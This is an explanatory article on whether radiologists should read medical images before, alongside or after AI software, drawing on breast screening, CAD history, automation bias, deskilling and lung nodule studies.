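# Who should read a medical image first, the radiologist or the AI

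## How radiologists and AI share the reading of an image

Radiologists are physicians who diagnose disease from medical images such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans, magnetic resonance scans and ultrasound. For decades they have also had software that examines the same images. Earlier versions were called computer-aided detection, and most current ones are neural networks trained on large collections of past cases. A hospital or screening programme that buys such software has to decide the order of work. The radiologist can read the image alone and then consult the software, view the image and the software's results together, or start from a list of cases that the software has already ranked. The order matters because radiologists who have seen the software's answer cannot be certain what they would have concluded without it.

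Reading an image means examining it and recording what it shows, and a reader is anyone who does so. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of perception, in which the radiologist never notices the abnormality, from cognitive errors, in which the radiologist notices it but mistakes it for something else. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), the radiologist combines several series of images, measurements and what the referring doctor has written or said about the patient, then approves the report and takes full responsibility for it.

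An AI tool usually returns much less than that. It may mark a suspicious spot on the image, for example with a circle or a coloured patch, or give a score for one spot or for the whole examination. Some tools give only a yes/no flag, which a department can use to move an urgent scan up the work list. Others produce a draft report, and Gleeson and colleagues expect forms partly filled in by software to become the norm. The type of output limits how the tool can help. A mark is useful to a radiologist who overlooked the spot, but adds little for one who saw it and thought it harmless. A score for the whole examination helps the radiologist judge how worried to be, but doesn't show where to look.

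### Counting right and wrong answers

Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, in which a programme invites women without symptoms for regular mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and calls some of them back for further tests. Sensitivity is the share of cases with disease that the reader marks as positive, and specificity is the share of cases without disease that the reader marks as negative. Prevalence, the share of all cases that have the disease, is very low in screening.

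In half of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists worked without AI. For that half, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a sensitivity of 73.8%, a specificity of 98.5% and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next is due. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports that these radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. Rounded to whole women, the figures are roughly as follows.

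| Per 1,000 women screened | Called positive | Called negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| No cancer | 15 | 978 | 993 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

(Five out of seven is 71%, which differs from 73.8% because of rounding.) Prevalence here is 7 in 1,000. Even with a specificity of 98.5%, three out of four women whom the programme calls back do not have cancer, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. The share of correct answers is a poor measure of a screening reader, because a reader who called every mammogram negative would be right 993 times out of 1,000 and would find no cancers.

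For three-dimensional mammography in the United States, a press release from the Radiological Society of North America reports a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 92.2%. Readers called 8.3% of examinations abnormal, about four times the Swedish share, and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000. Such comparisons need some care because sensitivity also depends on how long a study waits for missed cancers to surface. *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*, on screening in Taiwan, counts a cancer as missed if it is diagnosed within 12 months, the usual period. The Swedish trial counted missed cancers over the whole gap between screenings, or for two years after a woman's last one, and a longer wait turns up more of them.

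The Swedish figures come from double reading, in which two people read the same image and any disagreement goes to arbitration by a third reader or a meeting. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), two radiologists read each mammogram independently, with a consensus conference where necessary. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports that at least one of two radiologists noticed something suspicious in 6.3% of 22,673 mammograms. The programme dropped about half of these suspicions after discussion and recalled 3.1% of the women.

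The second radiologist to read an image can sometimes see the first one's opinion. This was the case in the Swedish comparison group, but not in the experiment *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Screening programmes therefore had to decide who sees whose opinion, and when, even before AI was an option.

### One mammogram in three workflows

Suppose a woman has undiagnosed cancer. Her mammogram shows a faint density with fine lines running out from it, a pattern that radiologists call spiculation and associate with cancer.

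In radiologist-first reading, the radiologist examines the mammogram and any patient information in the file, then records a provisional read before seeing the AI result. If the radiologist misses a density and records the mammogram as "normal", but the AI marks the density, the radiologist looks again and can revise the report or leave it unchanged. If the AI misses the density too, the error will probably stand. If the radiologist noticed the density but the AI did not mark it, the radiologist has to decide whether to keep the finding or drop it. Device makers call radiologist-first reading using the AI as a second reader, and *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (2024) notes that many approved products work this way.

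In concurrent reading, the AI's marks appear when the image opens, so the radiologist sees the AI's result before forming an opinion. The radiologist still decides what goes into the report and can still look at the unmarked image. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, a study of colon CT scans, gave readers in the concurrent condition both the marked and unmarked scans at the same time. But the radiologist records no provisional read before seeing the AI's result. If the software gives a density a low score and the radiologist reports the image as normal, no record shows whether the radiologist overlooked the density or saw it and deferred to the score.

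In AI sorting, the software scores every mammogram before anyone reads it, and the score determines how many people read the case, in what order, or whether anyone does. Conti and colleagues describe the rule that MASAI used in the half of the trial with AI. A commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 counted as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate, and 10 as high. One radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 9, and two radiologists read those with a 10. Two people will therefore look for the faint density if the examination scores 10, but only one will if it scores 6. If that person sees nothing there, no second reader can disagree and send the case to arbitration. The screening programme fixed the cut-offs beforehand, so no one weighs the individual case when it is sorted. The radiologist who receives the case can still call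 the woman back, whatever her score.

AI sorting determines who reads a case, but not when those readers see the AI's marks. In the MASAI trial, radiologists read each examination first without the marks and then with them, so the trial combined AI sorting with radiologist-first reading. People can easily overlook this when they cite the trial for one workflow or another.

Sorting examinations by AI score can also add a reading, whereas in MASAI it removed one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI result. Any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus conference, so the faint density could be discussed there even if both radiologists had missed it. Gleeson and colleagues use the term "AI as first reader" for the opposite extreme,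 in which the radiologist checks only what the software has marked. In 2023 no product was licensed for clinical use in that role.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring, a habit of judgement that matters throughout this dispute, means giving too much weight to the first opinion one meets or forms. Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, describe it as an initial impression that unduly influences the information that comes later. The first opinion may come from the software. In an example from Conti and colleagues, a radiologist is uneasy about faint spiculation but sees that the AI tool has given the lesion a low score, and reports it as probably benign. A later biopsy finds invasive cancer.

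The anchor can just as easily be the radiologist's own first impression. In one example, a patient with a known harmless cyst returns for a check, and the radiologist takes the mass in the same place for that cyst, although it has grown and its edges have become irregular. A provisional read made before seeing the AI result keeps that result from being the anchor, but it can become an anchor itself, because a radiologist who has just written "normal" may then find reasons to dismiss a correct AI mark.

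Automation bias depends more on where an opinion comes from than on when it arrives. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People follow an automated suggestion, or take the lack of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of checking the evidence themselves. The two biases overlap, and Conti's radiologist with the low score could be an example of either. They differ in radiologist-first reading, where the AI result arrives too late to be the first impression but the radiologist can still defer to it when revising.

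Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a false alarm, as when the software marks a harmless spot and the radiologist calls the woman back despite what the image shows. An omission error is missing something the software did not mark. Geis, Brady and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a joint statement of European and North American societies, warn that fast reading makes omission errors more likely. Low prevalence probably adds to the risk. Because 993 of every 1,000 women are healthy, an unmarked mammogram is nearly always normal, and a radiologist who reads it less carefully will seldom find out that this was a mistake.

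Lyell and colleagues measured both errors in prescribing rather than imaging. They had 120 medical students in the final two years of their degree enter prescriptions for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios, and correct alerts reduced this to 8.3%. In other scenarios, the system failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. Students missed the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of these scenarios and left out the safe one in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts.

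The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against the system's built-in drug reference. Neither interruptions nor more complicated cases made a significant difference. Students writing prescriptions differ greatly from radiologists reading mammograms, so the percentages should not be applied to radiology. The omission figure is still relevant because the students did worse with faulty alerts than with no alerts.

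### How a reader study works

Researchers usually test whether AI helps radiologists by running a reader study, in which readers interpret past cases whose correct answers the researchers have already established, for instance from a biopsy or the agreement of an expert panel. The same people read with and without the AI, and the researchers compare their sensitivity, specificity and often speed. In *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38 such studies of chest images, which ranged from 15 to 879 cases.

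The reviewed studies used two designs. In 19 studies, the readers first read the cases without AI, waited, and then read them again with the AI result displayed and no access to their earlier answers. This imitates concurrent reading. In 20 studies, including one that used both designs, the readers saw the AI result immediately after giving their own answer and could then change it, as in radiologist-first reading.

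The wait between sessions in the first design is called the washout. If it is too short, a radiologist may well remember a difficult cancer from the first session, and the researchers would then credit the AI with an improvement that came from memory. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* left six weeks between the two sessions. The colon study left two months for inexperienced readers and at least one month for experienced ones. The experienced readers read every case three times, once unassisted, once with concurrent AI and once with the AI as second reader. The researchers randomised the order of these conditions so that practice would not always favour the same one. The sequential design needs no washout, since the second look is supposed to build on the first, but readers know a second look is coming and may take less care over the first.

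All reader studies are somewhat artificial, and no patient's treatment depends on the answers. At the prevalence in the table, 100 random mammograms would contain less than one cancer on average, so researchers generally add many more cancers, and expecting to find cancer may change how people read. The radiologists in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* were not told what proportion of the cases had cancer, and they had no earlier images or patient history, which they would often have at work. Screening trials avoid these problems by following real patients, but they take years and compare whole workflows, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of order.

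Some people think the radiologist should read the image first and see the AI result afterwards. Others would show the radiologist the AI result from the start, and a third group would have the AI sort the cases before anyone reads them. The three groups disagree about whether the order changes diagnoses, what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, and whether radiologists can combine two opinions correctly.

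## The case for the radiologist reading first

Supporters of radiologist-first reading want two independent opinions on every image, and they doubt that a radiologist who has already seen the AI result can give one. They think the radiologist may add a suspicion after comparing a provisional read with the AI result, but should not drop one because of it. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, quotes the radiologist Carl D'Orsi, who told users never to change a positive read to a negative one because the software had not marked a finding, and to "trust your readings". Supporters also argue that reading first keeps the radiologist's errors separate from the AI's, makes the radiologist examine the whole image, maintains the radiologist's skills and leaves a record of what each concluded.

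### The first approved software

US regulators first approved software for detecting abnormalities in medical images on the basis that the radiologist would read first. In June 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000, a computer-aided detection program for mammograms from R2 Technology. According to the FDA (1998), the system marks areas for the radiologist's attention after the initial reading, to reduce "observational oversights". Radiologists still worked with film at the time. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported that a machine digitised the films, the radiologist made a preliminary interpretation, and the software then marked possible abnormalities. Three years later the FDA (2001) approved RapidScreen, which marks possible lung nodules of 9 to 30 mm on chest X-rays, for use "only after the physician has performed an initial interpretation".

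According to CancerNetwork's *FDA approves ImageChecker computer system*, radiologists in the early studies behind the approval found about 80 of 100 cancers without the device and almost 88 with it.

### Two sets of errors

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument from independence. Suppose that the radiologist and the AI each find 80 of every 100 cancers, and that the programme recalls every woman whom either of them flags. Their errors are independent if the radiologist is as likely to find a cancer that the AI missed as one that it found. In that case, the AI finds 80 cancers and the radiologist finds 80% of the remaining 20, or 16, so together they find 96 and miss 4.

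If the radiologist sees the AI result first, the absence of a mark may reassure them, so that they find fewer of the cancers the AI missed. If their detection rate for those 20 cancers halves from 80% to 40%, they find 8 of them and the total drops to 88. In general, the share of cancers found is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *d*, where *a* is the share the AI finds and *d* is the share of the AI's misses that the radiologist finds.

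| Of 100 cancers | AI finds | Radiologist adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (*d* = 80%) | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| Missing marks halve detection (*d* = 40%) | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Radiologist looks only at marks (*d* = 0) | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Full independence is unlikely because some cancers are faint or hidden in dense tissue, and a radiologist will tend to miss the same ones as the AI, whichever reads first. If *d* were 60% for this reason alone, the total would be 92. Having the radiologist read first can stop the AI result from lowering *d* further, but it can't make these cancers easier to see.

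Finding more cancers in this way also means recalling more healthy women. If the radiologist and the AI each clear 90% of healthy women, and their false alarms are independent, both clear only 81% (0.9 × 0.9). With 7 cancers per 1,000 women, as in the Swedish screening population, adding the AI to a lone radiologist under these assumptions would find about one more cancer per 1,000 women and recall about 89 more women without cancer. A radiologist who is reassured when the AI marks nothing would also raise fewer false alarms. If these halved along with detection, specificity would be 85.5% instead of 81%, which would partly offset the programme's loss of sensitivity. Supporters of reading first must therefore believe that finding the extra cancers is worth the extra recalls, or that someone can filter out the false alarms afterwards.

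*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows a similar trade-off with real readers. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that had been passed as negative at screening, including 31 from women who later developed an interval cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, compared with 32.2% without it, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, compared with 16.9%. Seventeen of the 19 found more cancers, and all 19 recalled more women.

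Breast screening in Europe already relies on independent readings by two breast radiologists, which European guidelines call for, as Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) note in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. These programmes limit false alarms by arbitrating between the two readings. Radiologist-first reading often involves no third person, so the radiologist has to arbitrate between their own provisional read and the AI result.

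### Searching the whole image

The worked example assumes that people look less carefully where the software has marked nothing. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tested this in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012). They tracked the eye movements of 47 people without radiological training who searched for a target in a noisy picture. Some saw marks on 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless shapes. When the marks showed where a target might be, people who had them found more targets overall than people who worked without them, but they missed unmarked targets more often and looked at less of the picture.

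In a companion experiment, the marks gave information about what an object was rather than where a target might be, and they did not improve people's results. People with marks again searched less of the picture, but they did not miss significantly more unmarked targets. Searching less of a picture is therefore not always worse, and the harm seems to depend on what the marks are for. The participants were also laypeople looking at artificial pictures, whereas radiologists have learned to search images systematically.

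Doctors show some of the same behaviour in colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, when AI draws boxes around possible polyps as they look. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on. If radiologists have to finish a provisional read before any marks appear, the marks at least can't influence where they look during that read.

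### Deciding before hearing advice

Psychologists had studied the order of opinions well before radiologists had modern AI. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, compared people who committed to an answer before hearing two advisers with people who heard the advisers first. They called the second arrangement cueing, because an early recommendation can direct what a person goes on to consider. Supporters of radiologist-first reading worry that an AI mark can direct a radiologist in the same way.

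Cognitive forcing procedures make people think before they can accept an easy answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI advised them and was sometimes wrong. In one version people had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, in another they saw it only on request, and in a third they had to wait for it. People in these versions followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

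The version of the experiment in which people chose first is close to radiologist-first reading, and radiologists can also follow wrong AI suggestions. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than the rest. Some radiologists in a busy department might therefore resent the extra step and hurry through it. Planning a meal also doesn't require searching an image, so the experiment supports the idea of committing first but doesn't show how much it would help in a reading room.

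Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, includes the same principle in a description of good reliance on AI. In this description, the clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. Sánchez presents this as a conceptual framework and has no data on whether clinicians who work this way do better.

### What the large US studies found

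Computer-aided detection spread through American breast screening before anyone had measured its effect at scale. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002. Radiologists used the software for under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

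In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 222,135 women screened between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted the software during that time. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Ridley reports that the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%, while the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80% to 84%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fenton's team also measured overall accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which combines sensitivity and specificity and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect reading. The area was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a 2011 follow-up that again found lower specificity and no gain in sensitivity.

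Lehman and colleagues then studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. By then the radiologists had had years to get used to the software, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with it did not change the results.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
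| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The differences in the first three rows could be due to chance. The fall in the last row is statistically significant, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it comes from a subgroup. The 107 radiologists read mammograms at sites with the software and at sites without it, and most of them used it for the great majority of their cases.

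Critics concluded that the software was not worth paying for. Lehman and colleagues put its cost at over $400 million a year, with no established benefit to women. In the accompanying commentary, Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering it, a demand The Hospitalist used as the headline of *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015).

Defenders of the software had already disputed the 2007 results. Stephen Feig, a professor of radiology, told Ridley that it had helped radiologists find 34% more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts. Fenton answered that many such tumours might never have caused harm. Another radiologist, Stamatia Destounis, objected that the radiologists with the software were less experienced and still learning to use it. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for 18 months on average, and that excluding the first three months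 did not change the results much. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports a 2008 comparison by Gromet in which single readers detected a larger share of cancers with the software and recalled only slightly more women. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, expected such programs to become more important if developers improved their design.

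D'Orsi, who had worked on the 2007 study, blamed the loss of accuracy on the many false marks and told radiologists to complete their own evaluation before using the software, as its designers had intended. The lower sensitivity of Lehman's 107 radiologists fits his warning. Radiologists who read as carefully as before, and use the software only to add suspicions, cannot miss more cancers because of it. If the drop is real, some of them must have searched less carefully or dismissed their own suspicions when the software marked nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier reader study by Taplin and colleagues, in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal when the software had left it unmarked, at least for lesions without calcium deposits.

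The studies are also a problem for D'Orsi's side, because the FDA had approved the software for exactly the order he recommended, and years of use produced no measurable benefit. Neither study compared one order with another, so the results cannot show whether radiologists ignored the procedure or the procedure failed. Even if radiologists had always followed it, false marks could explain much of the disappointing result. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, on the most optimistic assumptions, for every 1,000 women the software would help radiologists find one extra cancer and give them 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to dismiss. Those figures are for older software, but radiologists using current AI still have to decide which marks to ignore.

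### Keeping the skill of reading unaided

Radiologists need to be able to read images without help when the AI is unavailable, and to notice when it is wrong. Supporters of reading first argue that making a provisional read of every case keeps radiologists in practice. The evidence that AI can erode such skills comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

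Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether AI was used. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Examinations with AI in the later period had a detection rate of 25.3%, still below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance.

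The study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall was steepest in the two centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against attributing the fall to AI alone.

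van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published reply with the same title, accept that doctors may practise a task less once a tool does it reliably. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI fails, for instance by scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off. In answer to this and other letters, the Polish team described its own study as hypothesis-generating.

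Pedersen and colleagues have since followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate changed significantly from before AI to afterwards, but some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

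The two studies may be compatible. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI, but a hospital that intends to keep its AI would not benefit from that recovery.

The Polish result also raises a problem for the argument that practice protects skill. Those doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate fell anyway. If AI was the cause, frequent unaided work did not prevent the decline. The problem may be worse for a radiologist making a provisional read than for a Polish doctor working without AI, because the radiologist knows that help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection?* (2020), in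 which Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman imitated this situation with pictures modelled on mammograms. People who expected computer marks after their own search covered less of the picture before the marks appeared. Reading first lets radiologists practise, but how much skill it preserves will depend on how seriously they take the provisional read. No study described here has compared radiologists' skills after years of reading in one order or the other.

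### A record of who judged what

When the radiologist reads first, the hospital can store the provisional read, the AI result and the final report for each case. If the record for the woman with the faint density shows "normal", then an AI mark, then a recall, the AI caught something the radiologist had missed or dismissed. If it shows "suspicious", then no mark, then "normal", the radiologist gave up a correct finding after seeing the AI result. Concurrent reading would leave only the AI result and the final report in both cases.

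Over a year, a department could count how many extra cancers the AI caught, how many false alarms radiologists accepted from it and how many correct findings they abandoned. It could also tell whether a radiologist's unaided reading was getting worse. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and Sánchez wants hospitals to measure both directly. Provisional reads provide the unaided figures without a special test. The same record could matter in court if the parties dispute who overlooked a cancer.

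Such a record is reliable only if the software locks the provisional read before it displays the AI result. Otherwise, a radiologist can look at the AI's marks and then enter a "first" opinion that agrees with them. The safety-net effect is harder to rule out. A radiologist who relies on the AI to mark findings afterward will record a weaker provisional read than they would have without AI, and the department will overestimate what the AI contributes.

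### When the first opinion hardens

Opponents of this order object that radiologists may anchor on the opinion they have recorded and dismiss correct AI marks. In an experiment with veterinary X-rays, readers seldom revised their provisional reads. If radiologists behave the same way, the hospital pays for AI advice that comes too late to be useful.

Reading independently of the AI helps little if the radiologist then ignores its marks. In the earlier example, the radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, and the AI, if its errors are independent, marks 16 of the 20 that the radiologist missed. The total reaches 96 only if the radiologist accepts all 16 marks. If the radiologist rejects half of them, the total is 88, the same as in the example where missing marks halved detection. Stubbornness after a provisional read can therefore do as much damage as false reassurance in concurrent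 reading.

Supporters can answer that a low rate of revision is not a fault in itself. Most AI marks in screening are false, and a radiologist who changed the report after each one would recall many healthy women. How often radiologists reject correct marks matters more, and a department that stores provisional reads can measure this by checking dismissed marks against later cancers. It can also send such disagreements to a second radiologist, who has no first opinion to defend. That takes more of the radiologists' time, and reading every image before seeing the AI result already leaves little room for the savings many hospitals hope for when they buy the software.

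## The case for showing the AI result from the start

Supporters of concurrent reading think one pass through the images is enough. If the AI's marks are on the screen from the start, the radiologist can assess each one during that pass, and the department doesn't have to spend time on a second.

Supporters also think that marks are more useful during a search than after it. A radiologist who comes across a mark halfway through a scan can compare the spot with its surroundings and look for others like it. A radiologist who sees the mark only after a provisional read must overrule an opinion recorded a minute or two earlier to accept it, and the readers of veterinary X-rays seldom did so. Supporters also expect radiologists to agree more with one another if they all start from the same marks.

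The argument about overruling depends on how often radiologists accept the AI's correct marks after reading alone, and how many of the cancers the AI missed they still find after seeing its result. In the earlier example, a radiologist and an AI each find 80 of 100 cancers, and 16 of the AI's 80 are ones the radiologist missed. If the radiologist reads first and then accepts a share *r* of the AI's marks on those 16, the total is 80 + 16*r*. If the radiologist sees the AI result from the start, accepts every correct mark and finds a share *d* of the 20 cancers the AI missed, the total is 80 + 20*d*. Concurrent reading therefore finds more cancers when *d* is greater than 0.8*r*. For example, a radiologist who reads first and accepts three quarters of the correct marks reaches a total of 92, so concurrent reading is better only if the radiologist still finds more than 12 of the 20 cancers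 the AI missed. This comparison favors concurrent reading, because it assumes that radiologists accept every correct mark they see from the start, and in practice they dismiss some.

### Both orders on the same lung scans

Lung nodules are small round spots on a CT scan. Most are harmless, but some are early cancers. Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, reviewed 17 studies of AI for nodules, published between 2017 and 2022. In the studies that recorded time, concurrent reading was 11% to 30% faster than unaided reading, and second reading was 11% to 26% slower. Only two studies tested both orders, and sensitivity in those two was about two percentage points higher with second reading. The reviewers still considered concurrent reading much more practical, because radiologists have full schedules.

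One of the two studies, *Performance and reading time of lung nodule identification on multidetector CT* (2021), comes from Taiwan. Three junior and three senior readers searched 150 scans containing 340 nodules of up to 10 mm. The other, *Comparison of two reader modes of computer-aided diagnosis in lung nodules*, comes from a Chinese hospital. Its eight readers ranged from interns to experienced radiologists and read 40 low-dose scans of patients with cancers outside the lungs.

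| | Unaided | Concurrent | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: sensitivity | 64% | 80% | 82% |
| Taiwan: time per scan | 156 s | 124 s | 197 s |
| China: sensitivity | 44.3% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| China: time per scan | 235 s | 165 s | 294 s |
| China: false alarms per scan | 2.67 | 4.09 | 4.11 |

In both studies, the difference in sensitivity between the two orders could be due to chance, but the difference in time is much clearer. Each Taiwanese reader spent 73 seconds more per scan on second reading than on concurrent reading, or about three hours more over the 150 scans, and found about seven more of the 340 nodules. In a large American trial of CT screening that Ewals and colleagues cite, 96.4% of the positive findings were benign. Supporters of concurrent reading can reasonably ask whether those three hours would do more good elsewhere.

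The Chinese study may have favoured second reading, because all eight readers did that session last, after they had seen every scan twice. But the three senior radiologists who listed the true nodules could see the AI's marks, so a nodule that the AI missed was more likely to be missing from the list too. This would hide some of the harm if readers neglected unmarked areas. The gap was wider for the two experienced radiologists, who found 71.5% of the nodules with second reading and 66.3% with concurrent reading, but two people are too few to show that experience matters.

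The same study offers some support for the claim about agreement. Without AI, the weakest of the eight readers found 30% of the nodules and the strongest found 59%. The range narrowed to 58–72% with concurrent AI and to 57–77% with second reading. However, readers with similar sensitivities may have found different nodules, and readers who all follow the AI will also agree with one another when it is wrong.

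Neither study suggests that a provisional read made readers stubborn. According to Ewals and colleagues, the software in the Taiwanese study marked 86% of the nodules on its own. The readers found a smaller share in both orders, so they must have dismissed some correct marks either way. If recording an opinion first had made them much more likely to do so, they should have found fewer nodules with second reading, unless their own search turned up enough unmarked nodules to compensate.

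The software in both studies is now old. The Chinese hospital scanned its patients in 2017, and its program, InferRead CT Lung, already appears in a study from 2019. The Taiwanese readers used ClearRead CT, which suppresses the blood vessels in the image. Software that misses fewer nodules and makes fewer false marks could change both reading time and accuracy. Earlier results were also mixed. The Chinese researchers cite Matsumoto and colleagues, who found that concurrent marks raised sensitivity, and Beyer and colleagues, who found that they did not.

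*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled results by reading order, but its seven studies also date from 2010 to 2022. It estimates that second reading adds 78 seconds per scan, based on three studies, and that concurrent reading saves 11 seconds, based on two. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no change in reading time.

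Concurrent AI also produces more false alarms. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of lung screening, reports that concurrent AI raised radiologists' sensitivity for nodules large enough to need action by 5 to 13 percentage points and lowered specificity by 3 to 6. Marks made by people can have a similar effect. In *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, radiologists in a British lung screening trial saw marks made beforehand by radiographers, the staff who normally take the images. The radiologists read faster, and all but the most sensitive found more nodules, but false alarms also increased.

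A more recent comparison raises the question of whether either order is worth using in lung screening. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that Lee and colleagues compared several roles for the AI by net benefit, which weighs the cancers found against the people recalled unnecessarily. Only AI as a pre-screener, a form of AI sorting, had a higher net benefit than radiologists working without AI. The other roles identified no additional patients with lung cancer and significantly raised the recall rate.

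### Breast tomosynthesis

Digital breast tomosynthesis, the three-dimensional form of mammography, produces a stack of slices through the breast. It finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but takes radiologists longer to read. *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis* cites earlier studies in which reading took 38% to 76% longer, and describes the extra work as the main remaining obstacle to the full use of tomosynthesis in screening. Double reading makes the problem worse. It is therefore hard to persuade screening programmes to adopt a workflow that adds another pass through the slices.

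*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a tomosynthesis program that does more than add marks. It extracts a suspicious spot from its slice and blends it into a single overview image, so the radiologist can see the spot without scrolling through the stack. To read such an examination without AI first, the radiologist would have to start from a different overview image.

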